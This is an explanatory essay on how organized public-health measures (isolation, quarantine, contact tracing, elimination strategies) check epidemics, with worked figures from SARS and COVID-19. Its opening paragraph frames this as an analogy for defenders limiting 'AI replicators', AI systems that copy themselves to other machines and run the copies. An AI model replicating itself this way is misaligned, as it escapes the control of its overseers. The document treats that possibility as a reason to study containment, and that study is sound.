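# Organized public-health countermeasures as an intelligent check on pandemics

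## How an epidemic grows and what stops it

An epidemic is a sharp rise in the number of people with an infectious disease. Epidemics have often ended before reaching everyone they could have, partly because organized people noticed them, worked out how they spread and acted on what they found. Organized defenders might similarly limit AI replicators, which are AI systems that can copy their model and the software that runs it to other machines and start the copies.

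The biological side of that analogy has the longer record, with mixed results. The 2002–2004 epidemic of SARS, a severe coronavirus pneumonia, killed around 800 people before health authorities contained it. COVID-19, caused by a related virus, killed millions, and that virus still circulates. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difference to the large share of COVID-19 transmission that comes from people without symptoms.

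### Strength and speed

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections each infection causes. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. R0 is the value of R when nobody is immune and nobody has done anything to slow the spread. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) points out that R0 depends on how people live and mix as well as on the pathogen, so one virus can have different values of R0 in different places.

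Suppose R0 is 3, roughly the figure for early COVID-19. One infection leads to 3 more, then to 9, 27, 81 and, in the fifth generation, 243. Now suppose some measure prevents two-thirds of transmission. Each infection then causes one other on average instead of three, so the fifth generation still has only one new infection. A two-thirds cut stops the growth but does not reduce the number of new infections per generation. A deeper cut does, and the deeper it is, the faster they fall. A three-quarters cut lowers R to 0.75, and 243 infections fall to about 58 over five generations. A five-sixths cut lowers R to 0.5 and leaves about 8.

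Immunity lowers R in the same way. If R0 is 3 and two-thirds of people are immune, two of every three contacts that would have passed on the infection reach someone who cannot catch it, and R falls to 1. The herd-immunity threshold is the immune fraction above which R is below 1. In the simplest model it equals 1 − 1/R0, which is 50 percent for an R0 of 2 and 67 percent for an R0 of 3. That model assumes that everyone mixes alike, but the people with the most contacts tend to catch an infection early, and their immunity then prevents more transmission than the average person's would. Vegvari and colleagues cite a toy model of COVID-19 in which differences in age and social contact lower the threshold to 43 percent, and another estimate, under more extreme assumptions, of 20 percent in some populations.

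How fast an epidemic grows depends on both R and the generation interval, the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. If every interval had the same length g, infections would multiply by R every g days, and their doubling time would be g × ln 2 / ln R. With R at 3, a generation interval of 4.75 days gives a doubling time of 3 days, and an interval of 10 days gives one of 6.3 days. Real intervals vary, so early growth is usually faster than a calculation with a fixed average suggests.

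Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, argue that in early 2020 officials and the press paid too much attention to R0 and too little to the doubling time. Researchers can read a doubling time more or less directly from case counts. To estimate R0, they also have to make assumptions about when people transmit during an infection, and for a single observed growth rate of 0.25 a day, Pellis and colleagues obtained R0 values from 2 to 5.

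Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, show that a measure's success can be judged against either R or the epidemic's growth rate. A measure that reduces all transmission equally, such as a general reduction in contacts, must cut transmission by a factor of more than R. A measure that finds infected people and removes them from circulation must do so at a daily rate higher than the growth rate. If cases double every 3 days, the growth rate is about 0.231 a day, so an idealized search that removes people at a constant rate would have to reach them, on average, within about 4.3 days of infection. The two tests always agree on whether an epidemic will shrink, but the growth-rate test is easier to reason with when the measure is a search.

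### Why epidemics decline

An epidemic can decline without intervention because it runs short of people to infect. The standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, with new infections proportional to the contacts between the first two groups. As the susceptible share falls, so does R, and infections peak when the population reaches the herd-immunity threshold.

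Infections continue after the peak because people infected then still infect others, though fewer than one each on average. With an R0 of 3, the epidemic peaks when 67 percent of people have caught the disease, but about 94 percent have caught it by the end. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* that this overshoot, the share of the population infected after the peak, can reach at most about 30 percent, at an R0 of about 2.15.

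They also compared the model with the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, a Brazilian city where the virus spread largely unchecked in 2020. R0 there was about 2.3, for which the model gives an overshoot of 29 percent, and antibody data put the actual figure at 30 percent. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model puts the peak at 57 percent infected for that R0, whereas in Manaus R had already fallen to 1 when about 36 percent of residents had caught the virus. Something besides depletion was slowing the spread, perhaps the city's few restrictions, uneven mixing or people's own caution.

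Caution alone can stop an epidemic from growing. *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) models a population of 10 million in which people cut their contacts as daily deaths rise. R0 is 3, the infection kills 1 percent of those who catch it, and transmission halves when deaths reach 50 a day. In the simplest version, deaths settle near 100 a day, because at that level caution has cut transmission to a third and R is 1. If deaths fall below that, people relax and R climbs back above 1. This plateau can last for months, with about 10,000 people a day catching the disease and most of the population still susceptible. People also react late because deaths trail infections, and adding that delay to the model makes the epidemic oscillate.

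In most of the 17 US states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people had begun to move about more before deaths peaked. The simple model does not produce this pattern, but they could reproduce it by adding fatigue. Mobility data are also weak evidence about voluntary caution, because they do not separate people who stayed home by choice from people who stayed home under orders.

People can direct an organized response, unlike depletion or caution. Depletion requires a large part of the population to fall ill first, and caution as Weitz and colleagues modelled it requires visible deaths. A health service can look for infections before either has happened by testing people who have no reason to think they are ill. It can also focus on the main sources of spread, since for many pathogens a small proportion of infected people cause a large proportion of new infections. Thompson and colleagues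 note that investigators who trace infections back to their source can find the gatherings or people responsible and quarantine others who were there.

The people running an organized response can also learn, sometimes within days. Until 20 March 2020, the British government's scientific advisers believed that COVID-19 cases were doubling every 5 to 6 days. That day, Pellis and colleagues and a separate team at Public Health England both presented estimates of about 3 days. The advisers revised their figure, and the government closed pubs and restaurants the same day. This account comes from people who took part, and they mention that pressure for stronger measures was already mounting. Organizers can also plan. A government may accept severe restrictions for a time because it expects a vaccine. An epidemic can also slow because few susceptible people remain or because frightened people avoid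 contact, but neither involves this kind of planning.

Public-health measures can't be cleanly separated from people's own caution, because most of them work only if people go along with them, and people do so more readily when they are afraid or trust the authorities. A small outbreak can also die out by luck alone, when the few people who carry the infection happen not to pass it on. It would be a mistake to credit whoever was fighting it at the time.

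### Growth before a response

A directed response is useful only if it comes in time. If infections double every d days and the response takes effect at time T, infections multiply in the meantime by

2^(T/d).

Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed COVID-19 cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days before strong restrictions, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. The table compares that pace with a doubling time of 6 days, the upper end of what the British advisers had assumed.

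| Time before the response takes effect | Growth if d = 3 days | Growth if d = 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 15 days | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 30 days | 1,024-fold | 32-fold |

When infections double every 3 days, as they did with COVID-19, ten become about 50 in a week and about 10,000 in a month. Contact tracers can interview 50 people and find those they met, but they probably cannot do this for 10,000. Once cases exceed the capacity to test and trace, a government is left with measures that affect everybody, such as limits on gatherings. Adding capacity gains little time. Doubling the number of hospital beds gains 3 days, and a tenfold increase would gain about 10 days.

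The row for 15 days corresponds to a target that Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under this 7-1-7 target, health systems should detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the authorities within 1 day and complete their early response within another 7. The World Health Organization (WHO) has since adopted it, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand. At the pace of early COVID-19, a health system that just met the target would still face 32 infections for each one at the start. That may be manageable if the outbreak began with one or two people. But the early response consists of steps such as an initial investigation and an epidemiological analysis, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia. Completing these steps does not guarantee that transmission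 has fallen. Delays can also be far longer. Clinicians in West Africa misdiagnosed Ebola for months after the outbreak began in 2013, and more than 11,000 people died.

Responders face a further delay before they can tell whether a measure has worked. In early 2020 many countries confirmed cases mainly when patients reached hospital, which was at least 9 days after infection almost everywhere that Pellis and colleagues had data. On 13 March Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate themselves. Daily confirmed cases kept rising at the same rate for the next 9 days, growing about eightfold. A government that waits for the results of a weak measure before trying a stronger one therefore adds those 9 days to T.

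Exponential growth is a fair model of an epidemic only while R stays roughly constant, which requires that nearly everyone is still susceptible and that behaviour has not changed. One hundred infections that doubled every 3 days would pass 100 million in two months, so in most countries the model must fail before then. It fails gradually. In the simple model with R0 at 3, R falls to 2.7 once a tenth of people are immune. Caution usually slows growth before immunity does. The exponential model is also poor at the very start, when chance determines whether a handful of infections spreads further, and for diseases that pass mostly between neighbours, which may never grow exponentially.

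### What counts as stopping an epidemic

Public-health officials use several terms for success, and the standards differ widely. Containment means that every chain of transmission ends, as happened with SARS. Suppression means holding R below 1, so that cases fall even though some transmission continues. Britain aimed for suppression of mpox in 2022–2023 because officials judged that they could not eliminate the disease from the country in that time. Mitigation means reducing the harm, for instance by slowing the spread enough that hospitals can cope, whether or not R drops below 1.

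Eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero cases worldwide through deliberate effort, after which countermeasures can stop. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, according to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023), a review of WHO's goals. Elimination means zero cases in a defined area, with continued work to keep the disease from coming back.

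The line between suppression and mitigation is open to dispute. Streicher and Broadbent (2023), in *Pandemic response strategies and threshold phenomena*, object that R eventually falls below 1 in every epidemic, if only because susceptible people run out. A lockdown early in a wave might lower R to 1.2 and count as mitigation, while the same lockdown near the peak might push R below 1 and count as suppression, even though the early one saved more lives. This is a good objection to judging a policy by R alone. The objection is weaker if suppression means deliberately holding R below 1 while most people are still susceptible, because that definition excludes a wave that was about to subside anyway.

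Streicher and Broadbent also looked for a threshold in the results. They took the 46 richest countries by income per head, with a few exclusions for implausible data, and estimated how far each had postponed its COVID-19 cases until after July 2021, when vaccines were becoming available. Countries that had postponed more cases tended to have fewer deaths, with no sudden step at any intermediate level. The correlation was moderate, and the arrival of a milder variant makes it harder to interpret. The countries that had postponed almost all their cases were a distinct group, with 29 to 61 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 200 to 491 in the countries that had postponed least. Most of them were island nations that had eliminated the virus for long periods before they vaccinated.

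## Isolation and quarantine

The countries that eliminated COVID-19 for a time used some mix of isolation, quarantine and lockdowns. Isolation separates people known to be infected from others. Quarantine separates people who may have been infected, until it is clear whether they were. A lockdown restricts everyone in an area. The term has no exact definition, and Thompson and colleagues treat it as an informal name for combinations of highly restrictive measures. Lockdown and quarantine can also overlap, because a government may quarantine a whole neighbourhood, as Bell (2004) points out in *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*.

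A health service can isolate someone only after finding the infection, but it can quarantine anyone it knows was near a case or came from an affected place. A lockdown requires no knowledge about individuals, so a government can still use it after losing track of who infected whom. However, nearly everyone a lockdown restricts is uninfected.

### Quarantine before germ theory

Isolation of the sick is at least as old as Leviticus, which requires people with certain diseases to live outside the camp. Quarantine came later. On 27 July 1377, the Great Council of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik in Croatia, ruled that anyone arriving from a plague area must first spend 30 days in a restricted place. Ragusa depended on trade with the East, and *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002) explains the decree as a way to keep plague out without closing the port. According to *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era*,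 residents who entered the isolation area and anyone who brought food there without the council's permission also had to stay for 30 days. Other ports adopted the practice and lengthened it to 40 days, *quaranta* in Italian.

Officials imposed the 40-day quarantine before anyone knew about bacteria, thinking the delay gave bad air time to disperse from bodies and goods. Tognotti (2013), in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, suggests that the number 40 may have come from Hippocratic medicine, Pythagorean number theory or the Bible. Forty days was longer than the incubation period of plague, and long enough for infected fleas and the bacterium itself to die. Venice also made the captains of suspect ships speak to the health magistrate through a window because of bad air, and the window happened to block infectious droplets.

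Misunderstanding how disease spreads mattered more when officials faced diseases other than plague. European officials met cholera in the 1830s with the measures they had used against plague, which Tognotti judges almost irrelevant as a main defence against cholera or yellow fever. Cholera spreads largely through contaminated water and yellow fever through mosquitoes, so detaining travellers did not block the main routes of transmission. The exception was Sardinia, the only Italian region to escape cholera, where armed men in 1835–1836 stopped every ship that tried to land people or cargo. Tognotti thinks such a strict cordon could protect only small islands.

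### Why transmission before symptoms matters

Health services usually find infected people by their symptoms. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) showed in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that the success of isolation therefore depends on R0 and on the presymptomatic share, θ (theta), the fraction of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them.

Suppose an infected person would infect R0 others if nobody intervened. A share θ of those infections happens while the person has no symptoms, and isolation at symptom onset comes too late to prevent them. The remaining share, 1 − θ, happens afterwards. If isolation prevents a fraction e of these later infections, it prevents e(1 − θ) of the total, which leaves

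R = R0 × [1 − e(1 − θ)].

The effectiveness e can be either the proportion of patients who isolate or the proportion by which isolation reduces each patient's infectiousness. If R0 is 3 and e is 0.9, R is 0.57 when θ is 0.1 and 1.65 when θ is 0.5. Over five generations, 243 infections would fall to about 15 in the first case and grow to about 3,000 in the second. The table gives R for other combinations of e and θ, also with R0 at 3.

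| Presymptomatic share (θ) | R if e = 75% | R if e = 90% | R if e = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.50 |

Perfect isolation of the sick reduces R to R0 × θ, where θ is the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms. It can therefore stop an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0, meaning that the average infected person infects fewer than one other before falling ill. When θ is higher, better isolation of the sick cannot be enough, so Fraser and colleagues add contact tracing to quarantine people before they have symptoms.

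If the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, θ, is below 1/R0, isolation can control an outbreak by preventing a fraction e > (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − θ) of the remaining transmission. The numerator is the herd-immunity threshold, which is two-thirds for an R0 of 3. At that R0, isolation must prevent 74 percent of the remaining transmission if 10 percent occurs before symptoms, and 95 percent if 30 percent does. Few health services could reach 95 percent.

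The formula assumes that people go into isolation as soon as they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues account for delays by redefining θ as the share of transmission that happens before isolation, so every delay raises it. In Hong Kong in 2003, patients took two days or more to reach hospital even late in the SARS outbreak, and longer at the start. Smallpox causes a fever before its rash, so θ is higher if a health service waits for the rash than if it acts on the fever.

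Isolation also distorts measurements of θ. Contact tracers can estimate θ by counting the share of infections that came from people without symptoms, but isolation raises that share by preventing infections from people with symptoms. In the example with an R0 of 3, a θ of 0.1 and 90 percent isolation, each person infects 0.3 others before symptoms and 0.27 after them, so the tracers would measure θ as 0.53 instead of 0.1. An observer might conclude that isolation was hopeless even though it was working well. Thompson and colleagues therefore warn that a rising θ during an outbreak can be a sign that isolation is working.

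Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four viral infections. The third column of figures below is 1/R0, the highest θ at which perfect isolation would work.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Limit on θ (1/R0) | What Fraser and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Below 11% | 25–50% | Effective isolation of patients is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 10–25% | Isolation at 90% may fail; adding effective tracing controls it |
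| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | As low as 5% | Very hard to control even with 90% quarantine and tracing |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | As low as 20% | Isolation and tracing would have done little early on |

Some of these figures are rough. The upper limit for influenza comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where a respiratory virus spreads far more easily than in a town. The SARS figure is based on when patients shed the most virus, which may not exactly match when they infect others. The model also assumes that everyone mixes in the same way. Because the paper appeared after SARS had ended, its success in explaining that outbreak is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been.

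### SARS in 2003

SARS emerged in Guangdong, in southern China, in mid-November 2002. WHO received the first official report almost three months later, on 11 February 2003, according to its *Consensus document on the epidemiology of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). From late February, air travellers carried the virus abroad. It reached 29 countries and territories, with large outbreaks in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Toronto and Singapore. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. Doctors in Taiwan isolated the last patient in the last known chain of transmission on 15 June. On 5 July, after two 10-day incubation periods without another case, WHO announced that all known chains had ended.

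With no vaccine or specific treatment, health authorities looked for patients, isolated them, quarantined their contacts and tightened infection control in hospitals. They also tried to shorten the time between first symptoms and isolation. Several places asked whole populations to take their temperature daily, and set up fever hotlines and separate fever clinics.

Doctors usually had time to isolate SARS patients before they became most infectious. Investigators observed no transmission before symptoms, and patients were most infectious in the second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. The amount of virus in the airways peaked around day 10. In Singapore, patients isolated within five days of falling ill infected few others. Some patients did transmit the virus early, including two in Europe who infected people on the first or second day and on the sixth day of illness.

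SARS also spread slowly. Bell puts the average time between a patient's first symptoms and those of the people they infected at 8 to 10 days. With an R0 of 3 and a generation interval of that length, cases double every 5 to 6 days, compared with about 3 days for early COVID-19. Contact tracers therefore had more time to reach people before they became infectious.

The drawback of late infectiousness was that it concentrated SARS transmission in hospitals. Health workers accounted for 1,706 cases, about a fifth of the total. Taiwan had only 23 probable cases in its first month, but then one hospital lost control of the infection. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005) traces the largest cluster to a woman whom doctors reported as a suspected case on 9 April. Because she had no known contact with another patient, reviewers did not reclassify her as a probable case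 until 25 April, after the outbreak had closed the hospital. CIDRAP's *SARS in Toronto considered contained* recounts how Toronto had a second wave after SARS was thought to be under control there.

Isolation is the best-supported explanation for why SARS ended, given the Singapore data and the success of similar measures in places with very different governments. A shortage of susceptible people cannot explain it, since almost nobody had caught the disease. The contribution of each of the other measures is harder to determine, because authorities closed schools and cancelled gatherings while they were also improving contact tracing, and many people wore masks by choice. Even with these measures, health systems at every major outbreak site had reached the limits of their capacity, according to David Heymann, then WHO's head of communicable diseases, quoted in the agency's *Disease Outbreak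 News* (2003).

### The cost and reach of quarantine

Quarantine restricts many people who turn out to be uninfected. In an extreme case, Taiwan quarantined 151,460 people in 2003, and Hsieh and colleagues found that only 24 of them, or about one in 6,300, had laboratory-confirmed SARS. Travellers from affected areas and the classmates and teachers of suspected patients made up 74 percent of the people in quarantine but accounted for only one of the 24 infections. Among quarantined family members, about one in 800 was infected. Other places were more selective or had more infection. According to Bell, 2.7 percent of quarantined contacts in Hong Kong had SARS, as did between 3.8 and 6.3 percent in Beijing.

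Taiwan's quarantine also missed most SARS patients. Only 24 of the 480 patients whom laboratories eventually confirmed, or 5 percent, had been in quarantine. They were diagnosed 1.2 days after symptoms began, compared with 2.9 days for other patients. Because SARS did not seem to spread before symptoms, this faster diagnosis was the main benefit quarantine could offer, and it was probably modest, since SARS seldom spread in the first few days of illness.

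Using a model, Hsieh and other researchers nevertheless estimated that Taiwan's quarantine prevented about 461 infections and 62 deaths, according to *The expected economic burden on the healthcare system*. That would be 19 infections prevented for each infected person in quarantine. This is possible if each of them would have started a long chain of infections, but the estimate then depends heavily on how the outbreak would have gone without quarantine. Bondy, Russell and colleagues (2009) observed in *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario* that the case studies of SARS had produced no quantitative estimate of the secondary cases that quarantine prevented.

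Open defiance of quarantine was rare in 2003, which weakens another objection, that people will not comply. *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004) reports that Toronto recommended quarantine to 30,000 people and needed enforcement orders in 27 instances. This does not prove that everyone else stayed at home, but the city made it easier by providing food, thermometers and financial help. In Taiwan, public health nurses brought three meals a day and sometimes washed clothes or looked after pets. Parts of China relied more on police and cameras. Some of the most harmful failures involved no defiance. Several health workers in Toronto kept working while ill, perhaps because they mistook their symptoms for fatigue, and infected patients and colleagues.

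Thompson and colleagues treat adherence as one of the factors that determine whether an outbreak can be controlled. People are more willing to isolate if they fear the disease, and less willing if they lose income or if the infection carries a stigma, as mpox did. The value of e in the formula therefore depends on wages and trust as well as on the health service, and may differ considerably between two countries facing the same virus.

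Infected travellers also get through borders, especially when officials rely on screening. During the SARS epidemic, five countries and territories scanned more than 35 million arriving travellers for fever and found no cases. Health questionnaires from 45 million arrivals found four. Among 72 patients known to have brought SARS into a country, 42 developed symptoms only after they had entered, so fever scanners could not have detected them on arrival. Quarantining all arrivals for the length of the incubation period can catch such people, but it also confines every healthy traveller. Bell concluded that border screening should not take resources from the search for cases inside a country.

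### COVID-19 and New Zealand's elimination strategy

In early 2020, the virus that causes COVID-19 had roughly the same R0 as SARS but a much higher θ. *Interventions targeting nonsymptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks* (Lovell-Read, Funk and colleagues, 2020) uses estimates that attribute 48.9 percent of transmission to people who have yet to develop symptoms and 10.6 percent to people who never do, which puts θ at about 0.6. With an R0 of 3, 90 percent isolation at symptom onset leaves R at 1.9, and even perfect isolation leaves it at 1.8.

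Lovell-Read and colleagues then modelled how a place with limited resources could best prevent an imported case from starting an outbreak. The risk almost always fell furthest when health services searched for infected people without symptoms as well as those with symptoms, even when the former took much more effort to find. Mass testing makes such a search possible and, in the Fraser model's terms, lowers the share of transmission that happens before isolation.

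New Zealand restricted people whether or not they had symptoms. According to *Improvements and Persisting Challenges in COVID-19 Response*, the country reported its first case on 28 February 2020, and in March it closed its border to non-citizens and ordered everyone to stay at home. From April, most arrivals had to spend 14 days in government-supervised hotels. The average incubation period was five or six days, so a traveller who arrived infected would usually fall ill or test positive before leaving the hotel.

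The isolation formula helps to explain why broader measures could succeed. If isolation alone leaves R at 1.9, halving everyone's contacts as well brings it to about 0.95. Without isolation, contacts would have to fall by two-thirds. A country that has ended transmission can lift domestic restrictions for as long as its border controls keep infections out. Infections got through New Zealand's border in 2020 and 2021 and caused relatively small outbreaks, and the authorities responded with new local or national restrictions. The government switched from elimination to suppression in late 2021, during a wave of the Delta variant.

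*Lessons learned and lessons missed* compared industrialised countries during 52 weeks before mass vaccination and found that deaths from all causes in New Zealand, Australia and Iceland were 3 to 6 percent lower than they would have been without the pandemic. The probability that these decreases were real ranged from 82 to 94 percent. In the United States, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, deaths were at least 20 percent higher than expected. All-cause figures are useful here because they do not depend on how many COVID-19 deaths a country diagnosed.

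Geography accounts for part of the difference. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compared 193 jurisdictions and found 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands in 2020–2021, against 194 elsewhere. Five jurisdictions with an explicit exclusion or elimination policy had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected. On these averages, island location alone cannot explain their lower mortality, but five is a small group, and researchers dispute how much lockdowns in general achieved.

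The policy was a heavy burden, above all for Auckland, which spent more than six months in lockdown, according to a government statement in Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*. In March 2026 a royal commission judged New Zealand's response one of the best in the world but acknowledged that the period had left "scars", The Guardian (2026) reported. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) emphasizes the commission's criticisms that restrictions lasted longer than necessary, against public-health advice, and that ministers gave too little weight to jobs and everyday life. This emphasis is unsurprising, since the government openly blames its predecessor. The commission's praise and criticism are compatible, because elimination may have saved many lives and still have gone on too long in Auckland.

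Hong Kong also pursued elimination and kept COVID-19 deaths low in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the Omicron variant caused a large epidemic there, as Xin, Law and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*. Keeping a virus out leaves most people without the immunity they would have gained from infection, so the eventual toll depends on how well a place uses the delay to vaccinate.

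Whether COVID-19 was controllable therefore depends on the goal. If the goal is elimination, the virus was controllable for well over a year in New Zealand, which Thompson and colleagues cite as an example of that goal. If the goal is only to keep severe cases at an acceptable level, they suggest that COVID-19 might now count as under control wherever vaccination has made severe illness uncommon. With either goal, a rich country may be able to control an outbreak that a poor one cannot, and continued spread in the poor country can then reintroduce the infection to the rich one.

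## Contact tracing

When isolating the sick comes too late, contact tracing can use one known infection to find others earlier. Tracers look for people an infected person may have infected, so that the health service can quarantine, test or vaccinate them.

### The steps and what each one loses

Contact tracing usually starts when someone falls ill and seeks a test. A laboratory returns the result, a tracer interviews the patient about recent contacts, and the service tries to reach each contact and persuade them to stay at home. Every step takes time and misses some people. Some infected people never have symptoms or never take a test, so nobody traces their contacts. Patients forget some contacts and cannot name others, such as a stranger who sat beside them on a bus. Some contacts ignore calls from unknown numbers, and some who answer go to work anyway.

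England's national service, NHS Test and Trace, asked patients to list the people they had been close to within 48 hours of their first symptoms, according to *A Bayesian multivariate factor analysis model for causal inference*. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early October 2020 the service typically took 3 days from a patient's test to finish tracing a contact, plus any wait between first symptoms and the test. In that period, tracers completed the process for 83 percent of patients and 58 percent of the contacts they named.

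### Forward and backward tracing

In forward tracing, health workers look for the people a patient may have infected. In backward tracing, they look for the person or gathering that infected the patient, and then for everyone else who caught the infection from the same source. Although the source has often stopped transmitting by then, backward tracing is worthwhile when a few people cause most infections, because most patients will have caught the infection from one of those few.

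Suppose 100 infected people cause 200 new infections, so that R is 2. Twenty of them infect 8 people each, forty infect one each and forty infect nobody. Tracing forward from one of the 100 leads to 2 infections on average. But 160 of the 200 new patients belong to a group of 8, so tracing back from a new patient leads to a source who infected 6.6 people on average. That exposes 5.6 infections besides the patient's own. In general, the source of a randomly chosen patient has infected an average of

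R + V/R

people, where V is the variance in the number of people each infected person infects. If everyone infected exactly R others, V would be zero and backward tracing would have no advantage.

By 5 March 2020, while its outbreak was still small, Singapore had linked 75 of 92 locally acquired infections to a known case or place, partly through police work, according to *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020). England's 48-hour window was too short to find the source of most infections, because the incubation period of COVID-19 was usually longer than that. In the first large cohort study of backward tracing for COVID-19, extending the window by 5 days led tracers to 42 percent more cases, but they found these people later in their infections, when there was less transmission left to prevent.

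### How much tracing is enough

In the isolation example, an infection with an R0 of 3 and half its transmission before symptoms still had an R of 1.65 after 90 percent effective isolation. Suppose tracers also quarantine a fraction c of infected contacts before they infect anyone. Then

R = 1.65 × (1 − c),

which is below 1 if c exceeds 1 − 1/1.65, or about 39 percent.

This is harder than it sounds because c is the product of four probabilities. The service has to diagnose the first patient, the patient has to name the contact, a tracer has to reach the contact in time, and the contact has to stay at home. If each probability is 80 percent, c is 41 percent, which is barely enough. If each is 75 percent, c is 32 percent and the outbreak grows.

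Official statistics tend to overstate c. *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation* notes that reported coverage usually means the share of known contacts who were traced, which omits anyone the patient could not recall. Multiplying the two English figures, 83 and 58 percent, gives 48 percent. If the service diagnosed only half of all infections, c could be no higher than 24 percent, even if patients recalled every contact and all of them complied.

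The share of infections that a service diagnoses therefore limits what tracing can achieve. In *Effective contact tracing can halve mass testing frequency*, Srimokla and Petrie (2023) modelled tracing alongside regular testing of the whole population. For a virus like the 1918 influenza, testing everyone every 4 days left R at 1.3. Adding very effective tracing lowered it to 0.95, about the same reduction as testing every 2 days without tracing. With tests every 8 or 16 days, tracing helped less because the service found too few patients to start from. Tracing also added little to daily testing, which caught most people before they had infected anyone.

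The formula also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the further contacts that tracers can find through each traced contact who tests positive. Its most serious omission is probably time, since it assumes that tracers reach people before they infect anyone.

### What a few days cost

A rough calculation shows how quickly delay reduces the benefit of tracing. Ferretti and colleagues estimated from 40 pairs of patients that the generation interval of COVID-19 averaged 5 days, with a standard deviation of 1.9 days. If symptoms begin on day 5, about half of transmission happens before then, as in the isolation example. This presymptomatic transmission happens, on average, about a day and a half before symptoms begin.

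Suppose a contact caught the infection a day and a half before the first patient fell ill. If the contact enters quarantine on the day the patient's symptoms begin, almost all of the contact's own transmission is still to come. If quarantine starts three days later, most of that transmission has already happened, and the contact is half a day from falling ill and isolating anyway. The table assumes that tracers eventually quarantine 70 percent of infected contacts and that quarantine works perfectly.

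| Days from the patient's symptoms to the contact's quarantine | Onward infections prevented per contact reached | Effective c | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 67% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 83% | 58% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 59% | 41% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 1.34 |
| 4 | 7% | 5% | 1.57 |

Real contacts catch the infection at different times, so the true decline is more gradual, but the limit of two to three days is still about right. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a review of 32 papers, concludes that health services have two to three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80 percent of the contacts. In a model of Austin, Texas, isolating contacts in two days instead of five prevented about 40 percent of new infections, according to UT Austin (2022).

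### Two models from early 2020

Researchers had to judge whether tracing could contain COVID-19 before they knew much about the virus. In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020) simulated outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 cases. They counted an outbreak as controlled if transmission ended within 12 weeks, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases. Tracing fewer than half of contacts was enough to control most outbreaks with an R0 of 1.5, but an R0 of 2.5 required tracing more than 70 percent, and an R0 of 3.5 more than 90 percent.

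The model's central scenario had 20 initial cases, an R0 of 2.5 and 15 percent of transmission before symptoms. Patients whom tracers had missed were isolated an average of 3.8 days after falling ill. Under these conditions, tracing 80 percent of contacts controlled 89 percent of simulated outbreaks. When the average delay was 9.1 days, as in the early weeks in Wuhan, the share of outbreaks controlled fell to 31 percent. With the 3.8-day delay but a tenth of infections asymptomatic, it was 37 percent.

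Hellewell and colleagues write in their summary that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios, but at the end of the paper they write that tracing and isolation would be insufficient in most plausible scenarios. Both statements can be true if few countries manage highly effective tracing, but a health minister who read only the summary would have been too hopeful.

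Some of the model's other assumptions favored tracing. It assumed perfect isolation and no limit on the number of contacts tracers could handle, and its figure of 15 percent for transmission before symptoms was far below later estimates. But it also had traced contacts isolate only when they fell ill, and quarantining them earlier would have prevented more transmission.

A month later, Ferretti and colleagues concluded that ordinary tracing was too slow for this virus. They estimated an R0 of 2.0, of which 0.9 came from people who had not yet developed symptoms, so transmission before symptoms was almost enough to sustain an epidemic alone. They proposed a phone app to remove the delay between a patient's diagnosis and the warning to contacts. Phones would use Bluetooth to record which other phones came near them, and when a user tested positive, the app would immediately alert the owners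 of those phones.

An app works only if both people have it. Ferretti and colleagues therefore put its efficacy at

(share of people using the app)² × (chance that the app detects an infectious contact) × (reduction in infectiousness after an alert).

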